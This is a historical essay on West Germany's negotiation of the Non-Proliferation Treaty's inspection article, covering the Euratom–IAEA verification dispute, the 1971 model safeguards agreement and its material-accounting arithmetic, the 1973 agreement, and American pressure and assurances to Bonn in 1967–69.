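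On 9 November he suggested moving the reference to the IAEA's statute and safeguards system forward, to directly after the word "safeguards". The American version required the *agreement* to conform to the IAEA's system, while the Soviet version required the *safeguards* to do so. Leddy feared that the Soviet wording would force Euratom to adopt the IAEA's system as it stood. Foster privately advised Rusk to accept it, because it was better for Euratom than anything the Americans had told their allies they would try to get. The British thought that a comma would be enough to resolve the difference.

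Rusk kept to the text of 2 November and appealed to Gromyko. On 13 November Gromyko answered that Moscow did not like verification "en famille", accused the Euratom countries of blackmail, and said the IAEA would merely be checking papers.

The Americans used "verification" to mean something between fully duplicating Euratom's inspections and merely looking at its records. A West German paper of 21 November convinced Fisher that Bonn wanted to keep IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom countries. He thought no American government could defend barring arms control inspectors from Western Europe, even if Moscow accepted it.

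On 6 December the NATO Council still had not agreed on a text. West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg would accept only the text of 2 November, which the Soviet Union had rejected, and Italy had reservations about every version. Farley, a State Department official, had just suggested replacing Article III with a general appeal for safeguards. He argued that inspectors would see only the plants that a country declared, and that a government set on building a bomb could leave the treaty. Henry Owen, who headed the department's planning council, wanted to do the same if there was no agreement by mid-January. The disarmament agency replied that countries needed to know what their neighbours were doing. Egypt, for instance, would go on suspecting Israel unless somebody inspected Israeli plants. The agency also thought that the retreat would look foolish if people learned that the two sides had been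 a comma apart.

### The American and British offers

On 2 December President Johnson announced that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect everything in the American nuclear programme apart from work "with direct national security significance". Fred Mulley made a similar offer for Britain two days later. The allies had known of the idea for months, and Grewe had told the NATO Council in September that it made the American draft less discriminatory. Fisher hoped the public announcement would soften opposition in Bonn and Rome.

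The American offer partly met West German concerns. Brandt welcomed it as real progress towards "equality and mutuality of controls". Kiesinger wrote Johnson a friendly letter, and later let McGhee know that the letter replaced the paper of 21 November. On 6 December, however, Grewe was still asking for reciprocal safeguards. He also wanted the United States, before ratifying the treaty, to consider progress in the talks between Euratom and the IAEA.

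The United States and Britain gave up very little. They kept their weapons work closed to inspectors and made their promises outside the treaty, so Article III still imposed safeguards only on non-nuclear states. Inspecting American power stations could not prevent the United States from making bombs, since it was free to produce plutonium elsewhere. The offers had a commercial purpose, which was to make American and British firms face the same inspections as their West German competitors. They also meant that the IAEA would spend some of its inspectors' time on countries that already had nuclear weapons. Moscow made no such offer, and Kiesinger did not expect one.

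### Moscow gives way

On 15 January 1968 Roshchin asked whether the November text was Washington's last word. Fisher said it was, and Roshchin replied that Moscow would accept the text if the Americans turned Fisher's earlier remark about IAEA safeguards into a formal statement. Washington preferred to add a sentence to three principles that it already planned to announce. The first was that all parties must be able to trust the safeguards, so the IAEA must be able to give assurance that nobody was diverting material. The second was that states could negotiate through another international organisation. The third was that the IAEA should use existing records and safeguards, provided that it could satisfy itself that no material was being diverted.

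Roshchin also suggested a statement that the IAEA would take control if Euratom had not reached agreement within two years. Fisher objected that this would be a drastic change, since it would have restored the guillotine deadline. On 18 January the Soviets accepted the November text anyway. Küntzel quotes a report in which observers in Geneva called the result a miracle, and one of them thought Brussels had probably been ready to concede more. The bargain over the treaty's duration partly explains the Soviet acceptance. American officials believed that Moscow also wanted a full text on the table before the non-nuclear states held their own conference in August.

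Euratom's members had got much of what they asked for, though not all of it was in the treaty itself. Article III applies safeguards to material and lets states conclude agreements "individually or together with other States", but it does not mention Euratom or the verification of its system, so those points rested on the American statement. The eighteen-month limit remained, but missing it had no automatic consequence. Belgium asked for a written promise that fuel deliveries would continue if the talks failed, and the Americans said only that they did not expect them to fail. Euratom and the IAEA were left to settle how much an IAEA inspector could see, and they did not agree until 1973.

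### Spies and pretexts

The fear of espionage was hard to test in 1967, because the IAEA had done far less inspecting than the treaty would require of it. According to an IAEA report cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nobody has substantiated a case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970, and no government has complained of one. But the IAEA was reporting on itself, and a government might not notice a theft. The good record also does not prove that the fear was unfounded, because fear of spies is part of the reason the IAEA has elaborate secrecy rules.

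Japan had no Euratom to protect, but it also objected to inspection. In September 1967 its ambassador in Geneva told Fisher that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules and feared that the Soviets could use the new article to demand inspection of every plant. Japan later pressed for especially strict limits on what inspectors could disclose. West Germany's concern for its industry was therefore probably sincere too.

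But fear of espionage was not what held up Article III. The objections that American officials recorded from Grewe, Schnippenkoetter and Brandt in the autumn of 1967 concerned Euratom's legal position, discrimination and France. The closest the three came to raising espionage was their demand that inspectors check material and not facilities, which would have limited what the inspectors could see. Wolf Häfele's idea of measuring material only at strategic points served the same purpose.

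The dispute suited people who wanted no treaty. When the Federal Defence Council met on 12 October, the science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, and Karl Carstens, the state secretary at the defence ministry, reportedly advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty. They argued that France would escape all inspection if the treaty undermined Euratom. Brandt persuaded Kiesinger to take a more moderate line. Küntzel writes that the French government became involved in the Euratom question only to avoid giving Bonn an excuse not to sign. In December the American disarmament agency concluded that most of the difficulties with the allies came from Articles I and II and the treaty's unlimited duration, and that dropping inspection would not remove them.

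Euratom was more than an excuse for opposing the treaty. Brandt, who wanted to sign, defended it as stubbornly as anybody, and the Commission in Brussels had its own reasons for protecting its inspectors. But the dispute also suited the treaty's opponents. Küntzel notes that they had little need to attack the treaty's principles while Article III seemed likely to stop it. The attacks resumed within days of the agreement in Geneva, and on 24 January 1968 Kiesinger declared the treaty unacceptable in its current form.

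## How did the 1973 inspection agreement meet Bonn's conditions?

When West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, it made ratification depend on the agreement that Euratom and the IAEA still had to negotiate under Article III, as a telegram from US Embassy Bonn (1969) had reported two days earlier. Bonn also required that inspections cover only nuclear material and that inspectors follow its flow at "strategic points", a phrase Wolf Häfele had helped to put into the treaty's preamble. By 1971 his idea had shaped the rules for every treaty member without nuclear weapons, and by 1973 Euratom had negotiated further reductions in inspections for itself.

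### The inspector as meter reader

Häfele headed the fast breeder reactor project at the Karlsruhe research centre. Breeders would bring tonnes of plutonium into commercial use, and Bonn feared that inspectors would interrupt production and add to its cost. Under the IAEA's existing rules, inspectors could enter a large plant under the agency's safeguards at any time.

In Häfele's scheme an inspector could calculate whether any nuclear material was missing by measuring what entered and left a plant, without knowing how the plant worked. In February 1967 Schnippenkoetter told his staff that Bonn wanted as few human inspectors as possible and "black boxes on the chimney" instead. Küntzel compares the inspector Bonn had in mind to a gas man who reads the meter without entering the flat. He also finds it paradoxical that breeders, which made plutonium easier to divert, became an argument for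 less intrusive inspection. He has a point, but any inspection system would have had to rely on measurement, because nobody can judge by walking around a plant whether a few kilograms have gone missing from several tonnes.

Häfele's group then worked on the details. *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant* (Hagen, Nentwich et al., 1970) set out procedures for a plant of the type planned at Karlsruhe, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The work was done under a contract with the IAEA, so the agency was drawing on West German research while it negotiated with West Germany. A second report that year compared measurement with ways of guarding material without measuring it. Häfele's rule about where inspectors could go lasted, but according to Küntzel (1992), the group never managed to build instruments that could replace inspectors in plants handling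 plutonium and uranium.

Article III requires safeguards to respect the principle in the preamble, so Bonn could insist on that principle when governments met to write the detailed rules.

### The committee in Vienna

In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee to write a model agreement for all the treaty's non-nuclear members. Kurt Waldheim, an Austrian diplomat who later became UN secretary-general, chaired it. Delegates from more than forty countries held 82 meetings and finished in early 1971. People usually call the text INFCIRC/153, after its document number. The corrected edition is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972).

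The Americans, the Soviets and the IAEA's own staff wanted to keep as much of the agency's existing system as possible. West Germany and Japan wanted to replace it, and Britain mediated. At first the Americans and the British proposed basing the frequency of inspections on how quickly a thief could turn stolen material into a bomb. The IAEA put this at ten days for plutonium from a reprocessing plant, which would have meant a complete stocktaking every ten days. No commercial plant could have worked like that, and the committee dropped the idea. The model agreement still gives the aim of safeguards as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but defines neither term.

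Werner Ungerer, the chief West German delegate, settled many of the disputes with his American counterpart, Myron Kratzer, in restaurants, corridors and a swimming pool. Kratzer, who had no clear instructions from Washington, later told Küntzel that the two of them had reached the basic compromise, and that once the Americans were satisfied, they could persuade the Soviets. The Soviet delegation had strongly opposed strategic points but gave way after separate talks with Ungerer. Moscow knew that Bonn might not ratify otherwise, and it also wanted to encourage Brandt's new policy towards Eastern Europe.

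Under the model, inspectors on routine visits may see only the strategic points and the plant's records, as Bonn had asked. But a strategic point is any location that helps to supply the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards, so the IAEA could argue for more of them whenever it needed to know more. The argument therefore moved to the facility attachments, the confidential documents in which the agency and each government list the points for each plant. Küntzel's judgement that Ungerer achieved everything in his instructions rests partly on an interview with Ungerer, but the text largely supports it.

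Japan accepted special treatment for Euratom only on condition that Japan got the same, so the model agreement requires every government to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, which the IAEA then checks.

### How the safeguards work

The system resembles an audit of a bank, with plutonium and uranium in place of money.

1. The government declares its nuclear material. It sends the IAEA an initial report on everything it holds, and describes the design of each plant, before material arrives there if the plant is new. Mines and ore-processing works are exempt.
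2. The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas. These are areas small and well-defined enough for someone to measure whatever crosses their boundaries. If a process step is commercially sensitive, the government can ask for a special area around it, so that inspectors can check what goes in and out without watching the process.
3. The operator measures material at key measurement points, such as the entrances, exits and stores, and records every change. The government reports the changes to Vienna every month.
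4. From time to time the operator counts and weighs everything actually present. The difference between this physical stock and the stock in the books is the "material unaccounted for".
5. Between stocktakings, containment and surveillance help to show that nothing has moved unrecorded. Containment means walls, sealed containers and the like, and surveillance means cameras and other instruments.
6. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's books, check seals and instruments, and make their own measurements. They can also have duplicates of the operator's samples.
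7. The IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for in each area, and how accurate that figure is.

A reactor is fairly easy to check. Its fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, and in many reactors the operator changes some of them only about once a year. Inspectors can seal the reactor vessel between refuellings and monitor it by camera during refuelling. In a reprocessing or enrichment plant, the material flows through pipes as a liquid or a gas, and inspectors have to rely much more on measurement.

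The model also addressed the fear of industrial spying. Governments can reject an inspector, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board. They can have their own officials accompany inspectors, and can require inspectors to study sensitive designs on site instead of having the drawings sent to Vienna. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. The IAEA usually announces a routine visit at least 24 hours ahead for a plutonium plant and at least a week ahead for most others, though it can make some visits without notice.

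### How much plutonium can go missing?

The calculation at the centre of the system is simple:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a large reprocessing plant begins the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 5,000 kilograms in used fuel, ships out 4,960 and has 330 left at the end. The material unaccounted for is 300 + 5,000 − 4,960 − 330 = 10 kilograms. That is more than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA later adopted as the amount with which a country might make a bomb.

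But the figure may reflect only measurement error, because all these quantities are measured. If the combined errors amount to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through in a year, the uncertainty is 50 kilograms, or about six bombs. The books could therefore balance after a theft of 10 kilograms, or show that much missing when nobody had taken any.

A loss must be even larger for an inspector to detect it reliably. Suppose the standard error is 50 kilograms, so that the calculated figure falls within 50 kilograms of the truth about two times in three. To keep false alarms down to one year in twenty, the inspector must ignore any figure below about 82 kilograms (1.645 × 50). The inspector would then catch a theft nineteen times out of twenty only if it were at least twice that size, about 165 kilograms, or enough for some twenty bombs. With the same 1 per cent error, the method could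 reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth only in a plant that handled less than about 240 kilograms a year.

More frequent stocktaking helps against sudden theft. About 417 kilograms would pass through the plant each month, so the standard error would be about 4 kilograms, and a loss of 14 kilograms in one month would stand out. Frequent stocktaking helps much less against slow theft if the instruments err in the same direction every month, because the errors then add up to 50 kilograms over the year. Better measurement reduces this problem but does not remove it in very large plants, which is why seals and cameras matter so much there. Bonn had wanted inspection to rest on measuring flows, but this method was weakest in the kind of plant that a breeder industry would need.

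### The ceilings on inspection

The IAEA's earlier rules had set no fixed limit on how much inspection a large plant could receive. The 1971 model set a maximum for routine inspection, as Bonn had demanded. The maximum depends on the type of plant and on E, which is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of uranium at 3 per cent counts as 0.9 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03).

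One man-day means one inspector with access to the plant for up to eight hours, and 300 man-days make a man-year. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material can receive only one routine inspection a year. Larger plants have the following ceilings.

| Type of plant | Ceiling per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a man-year | Any reactor: 50 man-days |
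| Other plants with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E man-days, or 1.5 man-years if that is more | 5,000 kg of plutonium: 2,121 man-days |
| All others | One third of a man-year, plus 0.4 × E man-days | 500 tonnes of uranium at 3 per cent: 280 man-days |

For the plutonium plant, the ceiling is 30 times the square root of 5,000, which is about 2,121 man-days a year, or about seven man-years. That is generous, since it would allow nearly six inspectors to be there every day. But the ceiling rises much more slowly than the amount of plutonium. A plant with 500 kilograms, a tenth as much, can receive up to 671 man-days, so its ceiling per kilogram is about three times as high.

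These figures are maximums, and the IAEA has to keep routine inspection to the minimum needed. It must also consider how good the country's own accounts are, and how independent the accountants are of the plant's operators. Euratom had its own inspectors and could therefore argue for less IAEA inspection.

### Seven rounds in Brussels

The talks between Euratom and the IAEA opened in Brussels on 9 November 1971. Helmut Sigrist, a German official of the European Commission, led for Euratom and David Fischer for the IAEA. Sigrist announced that Euratom would do the inspecting, while the IAEA would check Euratom's books and sometimes accompany its inspectors. Fischer replied that the treaty had given the task to the IAEA, which was willing to work with Euratom.

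This stemmed from the old disagreement about "verification". In 1967 and 1968 officials in Bonn had agreed that the IAEA should check Euratom's system and have no right of inspection of its own, but they could not persuade their partners. The Dutch again threatened to act alone, and the five countries settled on a Dutch and Belgian formula that let IAEA inspectors make occasional visits to observe. Even then, Euratom's delegation had to consult the member states before every step, which gave the initiative to Fischer's smaller and more united team. Both sides had strong reasons to reach an agreement. The Euratom countries risked losing American nuclear supplies, and the IAEA needed Western Europe if its safeguards were to be universal.

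The negotiators agreed on a text on 21 July 1972, after seven rounds. Sigrist wanted to call it a verification agreement and Fischer a safeguards agreement, so they chose a neutral title. West German officials went on calling it the *Verifikationsabkommen*. The governments and the two organisations signed it on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the European Communities, signed too. The agreement and its protocol, known as INFCIRC/193, are in the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973).

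Most of the agreement repeats the 1971 model, with Euratom in place of the national government. Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends them to the IAEA in Vienna. The IAEA then verifies the "findings" of Euratom's system, as Bonn had wanted. However, this verification includes "independent measurements and observations" by the IAEA's own inspectors, which Bonn had not wanted.

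The 25 articles of the protocol limit how often IAEA inspectors use this right. They come at the same time as Euratom's inspectors and attend only some of Euratom's inspections. If they can achieve their purpose by observing Euratom's inspectors, they only observe. They may do more if the two organisations have agreed on it beforehand, or if an unforeseen need is "essential and urgent". The two organisations also estimate in advance how many days each will spend at each plant, and these estimates are in practice the maximum as long as Euratom does its share.

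According to Küntzel, Euratom's inspections came to between 20 and 50 per cent of the ceilings in the model, depending on the type of plant, and the IAEA's to between 6 and 15 per cent. At the upper percentages, the plutonium plant with 5,000 kilograms would receive about 1,060 man-days of inspection a year from Euratom and 320 from the IAEA, which is less than one IAEA inspector a day. A reactor would receive 25 man-days from Euratom and seven or eight from the IAEA.

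Fischer defended this as sound sampling in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation he wrote for the agency. Euratom takes samples to check the operator, and the IAEA takes duplicates of some of them to check both. He called this a "thin" layer on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. It works if the samples are truly random and the IAEA can test both the operator's measurements and Euratom's. Fischer was defending his own compromise, but his reasoning is correct if Euratom's inspectors are independent of the governments whose plants they check. Moscow had doubted that independence in 1967.

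France stayed outside the agreement and resisted the lighter rules that the other member states wanted for Euratom's own inspectors. Nuclear shipments between member states, including those to and from France, were free of special IAEA checks.

### From signature to inspection

The agreement still took almost four years to enter into force. The member states had to ratify it, and Euratom had to rewrite its regulations because its inspectors had wider rights than the new system allowed the IAEA. The new regulation took effect in January 1977 and the agreement on 21 February. IAEA inspectors first came to West Germany that March, more than seven years after Bonn signed the treaty.

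By then the IAEA no longer liked the bargain. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and governments had become more worried about plants that separate plutonium or enrich uranium. The Soviet and American representatives in Vienna asked for new talks, and Fischer went back to Brussels. The two organisations agreed to replace observation with joint teams in these plants. Euratom supplied more of the inspectors, but both organisations had equal rights and could analyse the data independently. This gave the IAEA back part of what it had given up in 1972. In return, Euratom's own inspectors had to keep to the strategic points in these plants.

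An act of January 1980 also let West German operators refuse an inspection measure that disturbed their work more than necessary or endangered confidential information. In 1985 the IAEA was still complaining in public about its difficulties with Euratom.

Bonn got less than it had hoped for on equal treatment with the nuclear powers. Washington did not turn Johnson's 1967 offer into a signed agreement until November 1977, and the agreement took effect in December 1980, according to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. By 1985 the IAEA was inspecting four of about 250 civilian nuclear plants in the United States, so American firms carried a lighter burden than German ones.

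### What the limits cost later

Inspectors who check only the material a government declares cannot find what it hides from them. Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had secretly been working to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspectors had no right to enter.

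Küntzel calls Iraq the clearest proof that the approach Bonn had helped write into the treaty had failed. He is right that the limits on access did harm, since an inspector who could have entered the next building at Tuwaitha might have noticed something. But Küntzel blames the West German campaign too much. The IAEA's older system covered only the plants that governments submitted to it, so it would not have led inspectors to a secret one either.

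The 1971 model also restricted inspectors less than the practice that developed under it. It covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether declared or not, and the IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" at other locations if its information is inadequate. The government has to agree, but if it refuses, the Board can demand urgent action. Before 1991 the IAEA had never used this power to look for a hidden plant. It had no intelligence of its own on where to look, and its member governments had spent years insisting that it disturb them as little as possible, with West Germany among the most insistent.

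Iraq also had highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that the IAEA did inspect, and the accounts for it were in order. After invading Kuwait in 1990, the Iraqi government planned to use this uranium to build a bomb quickly, accepting that the inspectors would find out. More man-days of inspection would not have stopped it. Safeguards can warn other countries, but they cannot keep a government from using its own material.

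In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which governments can add to their existing agreements. It gives inspectors more information and access to places beyond the strategic points, and lets them take environmental samples that can reveal traces of secret work. The IAEA now aims to provide assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities" as well as declared material. Germany took a defensive position in the negotiations on the protocol and was largely isolated.

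## What pressure and what assurances came from Washington?

In February 1967 Strauss told Kiesinger that Bonn must not sign the treaty under American blackmail. Washington had the means to blackmail Bonn. It kept more than 200,000 soldiers in West Germany, its nuclear weapons deterred a Soviet attack, and West German power stations would run on enriched uranium that hardly any other Western country could supply. A government that depends so much on another is careful not to annoy it, even without a threat. Over the NPT, American officials mostly warned Bonn about other countries' reactions and gave it assurances, while the plainest American threat of these years was about money.

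### Troops and dollars

American troops spent dollars in Germany, and the West German central bank could exchange those dollars for American gold. From 1961 Bonn therefore agreed to buy American weapons worth about as much as the troops cost. The agreement for the two years to June 1967 set these "offset payments" at 1.35 billion dollars, and Defense Secretary McNamara had made it clear that troop numbers depended on the money. By 1966 the West German forces had bought most of what they needed, and the federal government was short of money. Erhard went to Washington that September to ask for easier terms, and Johnson refused.

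A month later the FDP's ministers left Erhard's cabinet in a quarrel over the budget, and on 30 November he resigned. Henry Cabot Lodge, who became American ambassador in Bonn in 1968, thought the payments had brought Erhard down. In a memorandum of October 1968, printed in *Germany and Berlin, 1969–1972*, he called the haggling over them "a cancer eating away at our relations". But Lodge had not been in Bonn in 1966, and he was arguing for a new deal on troops and payments. The payments probably hastened Erhard's fall but were not the only cause, since he also faced a slowing economy and a bad result for his party in North Rhine-Westphalia that July.

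On the same visit to Washington, Erhard gave up hope of the shared nuclear fleet, but Johnson gave him nothing on the payments in return. This is evidence against a trade, although it is natural to suspect one because American and Soviet diplomats were working on Articles I and II in New York that week. Lodge's memorandum, which is largely about what had soured relations between the United States and West Germany, does not mention the treaty. Erhard's fall happened to help the treaty, because the next government made Brandt foreign minister.

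The United States, Britain and West Germany settled their dispute over money in the spring of 1967. The West German central bank promised not to turn its dollars into gold and agreed to buy 500 million dollars' worth of American government bonds. Washington planned to bring home up to 35,000 troops, who would stay assigned to NATO. Schnippenkoetter was negotiating over the treaty text during the same weeks, but the settlement did not cover the treaty.

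After that, the pressure to withdraw troops came mainly from Congress, where many members wanted large cuts in Europe because of the Vietnam War and the outflow of dollars. In January 1968 officials in Bonn thought further allied withdrawals were inevitable and therefore worried more about nuclear blackmail, according to the history released by the U.S. Department of State. The campaign in Congress made it riskier for Bonn to quarrel with the president, who was resisting the cuts, though its supporters were not trying to make Bonn sign the treaty.

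### Warnings and fuel

Kennedy's remark in 1962 that the United States might have to "haul out" concerned a West German weapons programme, not a refusal to sign a treaty. *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (Goroku, 2018), a study of American and British files for 1968 and 1969, reports nothing as blunt over the NPT. The closest came after Rusk met Strauss on 23 July 1968, when the Americans were warning Bonn that delay would anger Western as well as Eastern countries. Scholars who think Washington coerced West Germany cite that meeting. Goroku accepts that American policy was partly coercive but points out that Washington was offering assurances at the same time.

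West Germany risked isolation if it refused to sign. In April 1967 the background paper for Adenauer's funeral, held by the National Security Archive, predicted that "the international pressure on them to sign will be tremendous". The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had already told a press conference in London that West Germany should sign "whether she wants this or not", according to the State Department's *Kosygin's Remarks on Non-Proliferation in London* (1967). American diplomats could therefore present the risk of isolation as a fact rather than a threat, though they had helped create it by spending two years collecting support for the treaty.

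Strauss had heard that Washington might cut off enriched uranium, but there is no sign that an American official threatened Bonn with this. No threat was needed, because the treaty prohibited exporting nuclear material without safeguards. Once the treaty was in force, the United States might have to stop deliveries to the Euratom countries if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree on inspection.

Within days of President Richard Nixon taking office, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, circulated a paper on the treaty. Attached to Kissinger's *NSC Meeting, January 29, 1969* (1969), it recorded Euratom's fear that Washington "may consider itself obligated by the treaty" not to supply nuclear fuel. According to the paper, Euratom had not begun talks with the IAEA because Bonn and Rome had not signed. Bonn was therefore prolonging the uncertainty it complained about by staying out.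 Its longer-term answer was to produce enriched uranium itself, and in March 1970 it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to build enrichment plants together, partly to depend less on American supply.

### Johnson runs out of time

According to the National Security Archive, Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty as it stands now", but West Germany did not sign it when it opened for signature on 1 July 1968. One of its worries was that any member could leave NATO on a year's notice from 1969, while the NPT would last for twenty-five years. West Germany might therefore lose NATO's protection and still be bound not to acquire nuclear weapons.

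In February 1968, Georg Duckwitz, the state secretary at the Foreign Office, sought a "solemn declaration" from Johnson that the United States would keep nuclear and conventional forces ready to defend Europe for as long as necessary and as its allies wished. In talks in Washington, he also asked that the declaration be sent to Moscow with the American interpretations of the treaty and included in the Senate's ratification proceedings. Eugene Rostow, an under secretary of state, replied that such guarantees would be hard to achieve without a new treaty, and that the declaration might suggest NATO was about to end. He offered a strong reaffirmation of the existing alliance and added that any fundamental change in its guarantee would justify leaving the NPT. Bonn was not satisfied, according to the history released by the U.S. Department of State.

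That spring Rusk told Kurt Birrenbach, the CDU deputy, that there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected the American interpretations. When Birrenbach suggested ratifying with a reservation that the end of NATO would be grounds for withdrawal, Rusk proposed putting the point in a Bundestag resolution instead. At a meeting of NATO ministers in Reykjavik in June, Brandt said that confidence in the alliance was the most important test for joining the treaty. Rusk answered that the United States would honour its commitments in full for as long as the Europeans wished. At the signing ceremony Johnson promised to meet all American obligations under existing mutual security treaties, but did not name NATO.

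On the night of 20 August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia. Moscow had been claiming that two articles of the UN Charter allowed it to intervene in West Germany as a former enemy state, and West Germans now took the claim much more seriously. In September the United States, Britain and France declared that no such right existed and said that NATO would respond at once to an attack. Rusk repeated this at the United Nations and told Gromyko that Moscow should ease its diplomatic campaign so that Bonn could sign.

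The invasion also deprived Johnson of what would have been his best argument, that the United States had already ratified. A Senate committee approved the treaty in September by thirteen votes to three. But Nixon, then the Republican candidate for president, called for a delay while Soviet troops occupied Czechoslovakia, and on 11 October the Senate postponed its vote. Johnson considered recalling the Senate after the election, but his defense secretary warned that it might reject the treaty, the leaders of both parties were unenthusiastic, and Nixon would not support the idea. Johnson had believed that American ratification would let him press Bonn to follow. The treaty's opponents in Bonn now treated the matter as closed until the new president took office.

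### Nixon's instruction

Nixon had little faith in the treaty. He told his National Security Council on 29 January 1969 that a country that wanted nuclear weapons could simply break it. He went ahead with it because abandoning the treaty would look bad abroad and at home, and would complicate the arms talks he wanted with Moscow. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (1969), dated 5 February, announced that Nixon would ratify. It also ordered that there be "no efforts by the U.S. Government to pressure other nations", in particular West Germany, to do the same. Kissinger's *Actions Resulting from the National Security Council Meeting of January 29, 1969* (1969) told officials to avoid any hint of "arm twisting".

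Some historians have, with some reason, read the instruction as a sign of indifference to the spread of nuclear weapons. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger, recalled him thinking that the spread might be a good thing, since many large countries would get the weapons anyway. But Goroku finds no evidence that Nixon or Kissinger wanted West Germany to keep the nuclear option. They knew that Strauss was threatening to resign if Bonn signed, and that West Germany would vote in September. American pressure could turn the treaty into an election issue and delay the signature. Nixon told his council that he wanted to give the West Germans time to agree among themselves, and in May an American official told the British that the policy aimed at an early West German signature.

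Washington remained interested in the result. On the same day as the instruction, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969) ordered a review of US options "to influence the decisions of these key countries".

At a press conference on 4 March, Nixon said that he had not pressed Bonn, publicly or privately, and did not intend to. The secret papers largely support this. An analysis attached to Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin, March 11, 1969* (1969) advised against telling Bonn whether to accept the latest Soviet wording, because this was a matter of internal German politics. It also warned against giving the Germans grounds to claim that Washington approved of their not signing. Rusk had taken a very different tone the summer before.

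Kissinger was more active with the Soviets. On 3 March he told Dobrynin that some reassurance for the Germans on the UN Charter would make it much easier for them to sign. Eight days later Dobrynin showed him the next Soviet note to Bonn and said that American suggestions had influenced it. Nixon had warned Dobrynin on 17 February, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that trouble over Berlin would make it much harder to get the treaty through the Senate. The Senate approved it on 13 March by 83 votes to 15.

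The lack of American pressure gave Bonn an excuse to delay. On 11 April the government's spokesman, Günter Diehl, cited it as a reason why there was plenty of time (Hughes 1969, *FRG*). Kiesinger had asked Nixon how the public could accept a signature while Moscow claimed a right to intervene. Yet in a poll that March, 43 per cent of West Germans favoured the treaty and 29 per cent opposed it, and even among supporters of Kiesinger's own party more favoured it than opposed it. Kiesinger feared his deputies more than his voters, and in June he decided not to sign before the election.

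A State Department paper of July 1969 concluded that American restraint had kept the treaty from souring relations with Bonn but had not brought Bonn any closer to signing. It is hard to say whether pressure would have worked better. Hughes had reported in April that even Brandt was pressing less hard for signature, because the SPD was unsure the treaty would help it at the polls.

### Moscow waits for Bonn

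The Soviet government had less patience and still refused to ratify before West Germany signed. On 1 April 1969 Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, complained to the new secretary of state, William Rogers, that Brandt would speak in favour of signing and Kiesinger would promptly point out that Brandt had no authority to do so. Kuznetsov said Moscow did not want to be deceived. He argued that Washington was mainly responsible for getting West Germany to join, because American negotiators had assured the Soviets that it would. In May Kosygin wrote to Nixon, asking him to use his influence and repeating that Soviet ratification depended on Bonn.

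Nixon still did not press Bonn. Instead, in early April, his government proposed that the two superpowers deposit their ratification documents on the same day, an idea that had come from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Bonn liked the plan because it would prevent Moscow from waiting until the United States was bound and then disputing the American interpretations of Articles I and II. But some people in Bonn had been waiting for the United States to ratify, and under the plan it would not complete its ratification until the Soviet Union did, while the Soviet Union was waiting for West Germany.

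Brandt ended the deadlock on 22 September, a week before the election, by telling Gromyko that the next West German government would sign without asking for Soviet ratification first. Gromyko asked Rogers about this the same day, and Rogers pressed him again to accept the joint deposit. By early November, with Brandt in office as chancellor, Moscow had agreed. Nixon signed the American ratification document on 24 November, and the Soviet Union completed its own procedure the same day, four days before Bonn signed. The two governments then held back the deposit, the step that made ratification count, until the treaty took effect on 5 March 1970.

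### The last talks

Egon Bahr, Brandt's adviser, went to Washington in mid-October with a timetable for signature. He promised Kissinger that the delegation that would follow him was not coming to raise new problems. Helmut Roth, head of disarmament at the Foreign Office, led the West German delegation at the talks from 29 to 31 October. Farley (1969), in *US-FRG Consultations on NPT*, a record of his conversation with Rogers, reports that Roth was still asking for American support for a lasting seat on the IAEA's board and a new statement of the American commitment to West Germany and Berlin.

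Rogers did not object to the seat, but he was uneasy about the statement because even repeating an existing commitment might look like extending it. Nixon had told the council in January that the slightest suggestion of wider guarantees would cause the Senate to reject the treaty. Roth replied to Rogers that the statement mattered to a government that was giving up nuclear weapons for its own defence. They agreed to look for wording close to that of the treaties already in force.

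Rogers (1969), in *Reaffirmation of NATO at the Time of FRG Signing of Non-Proliferation Treaty*, asked Nixon to approve the result and assured him that it "in no way adds" to existing commitments. Kissinger's staff disliked it. Helmut Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger in *The NPT and FRG Request for US Statement on NATO* that the text was "painful in the extreme". He thought it linked the treaty to the coming strategic arms talks and promised the Germans that wonderful things would follow from their signature. But the State Department had already negotiated it with Bonn, so he thought nothing could be done. Kissinger approved it for the president on 12 November. A week later Nixon told him they should get the thing signed, announce it and be done with it, since they would get the credit anyway.

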